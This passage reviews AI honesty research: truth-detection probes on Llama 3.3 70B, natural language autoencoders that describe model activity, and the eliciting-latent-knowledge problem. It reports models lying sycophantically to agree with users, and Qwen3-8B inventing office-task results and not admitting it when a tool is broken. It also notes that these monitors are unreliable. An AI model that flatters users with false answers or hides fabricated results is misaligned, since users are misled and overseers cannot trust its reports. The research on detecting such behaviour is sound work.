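In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to detect truth in several areas, including empirical facts, logic and fiction. A probe trained in one area generally worked in the others. But on cases where the model changed its answer to a science question to agree with a user, such a probe separated honest answers from lies only slightly better than chance, scoring about 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

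A probe trained on all the kinds of lying together worked well on all of them, so the information was present. But finding it required labelled examples in which the truth and the user's belief differed, which an evaluator with a false belief can't supply. Ying and colleagues got around this by first asking the model each question without the user's opinion, then counting a change of answer as a lie when the opinion was included. But the users claimed expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics, so the model may sometimes have treated their opinion as evidence and changed its best guess.

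In a newer method, one model describes another model's internal activity in words, and a third tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to infer a writer's age group or native language, or the period in which a book was written. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking, the model did better with descriptions of its own activity than with the text itself. The activity evidently contained information that the model didn't use when asked directly.

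Bazzani and Mossing also gave the model office tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken. They kept the cases in which it invented a result and didn't admit it. These cases are close to the hidden CUDA failure. Some descriptions of the model's activity while it was inventing the result contained phrases such as "mock license records". But the results varied greatly between training runs, so this isn't yet a dependable way to catch such failures.

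The descriptions can be false, because training rewards them for making the activity easy to reconstruct. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a true description always beat descriptions of other activity, but it won only 56% to 64% of comparisons against fluent versions of itself with one to four false claims. Briefly rewarding true claims at the end of training made Bazzani and Mossing's descriptions more accurate, but only for claims that a judge could check against the text.

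### When the learner has no word for it

Friedl and colleagues assume that the learner and the evaluator divide the world into the same variables and that every question refers to one of them. Christiano, Cotra and Xu treat the possibility that this is false as a central part of the problem.

The reporter can easily translate between some ways of representing the world. A person might think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a thief's bag or abroad, while the predictor records what is at each point in space. The reporter can search those points for the diamond and see which description fits. But a predictor might also forecast events from patterns in whole societies without representing what any individual believes, which would make questions about those beliefs harder for the reporter to answer.

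Suppose a learner of this kind predicts how many people will cross the walker's bridge each evening. If someone asks it whether the walker thinks the bridge is closed, the learner has no belief about her belief to report, so the definition of an honest answer doesn't apply. The learner may still be able to predict which answer the evaluator would accept.
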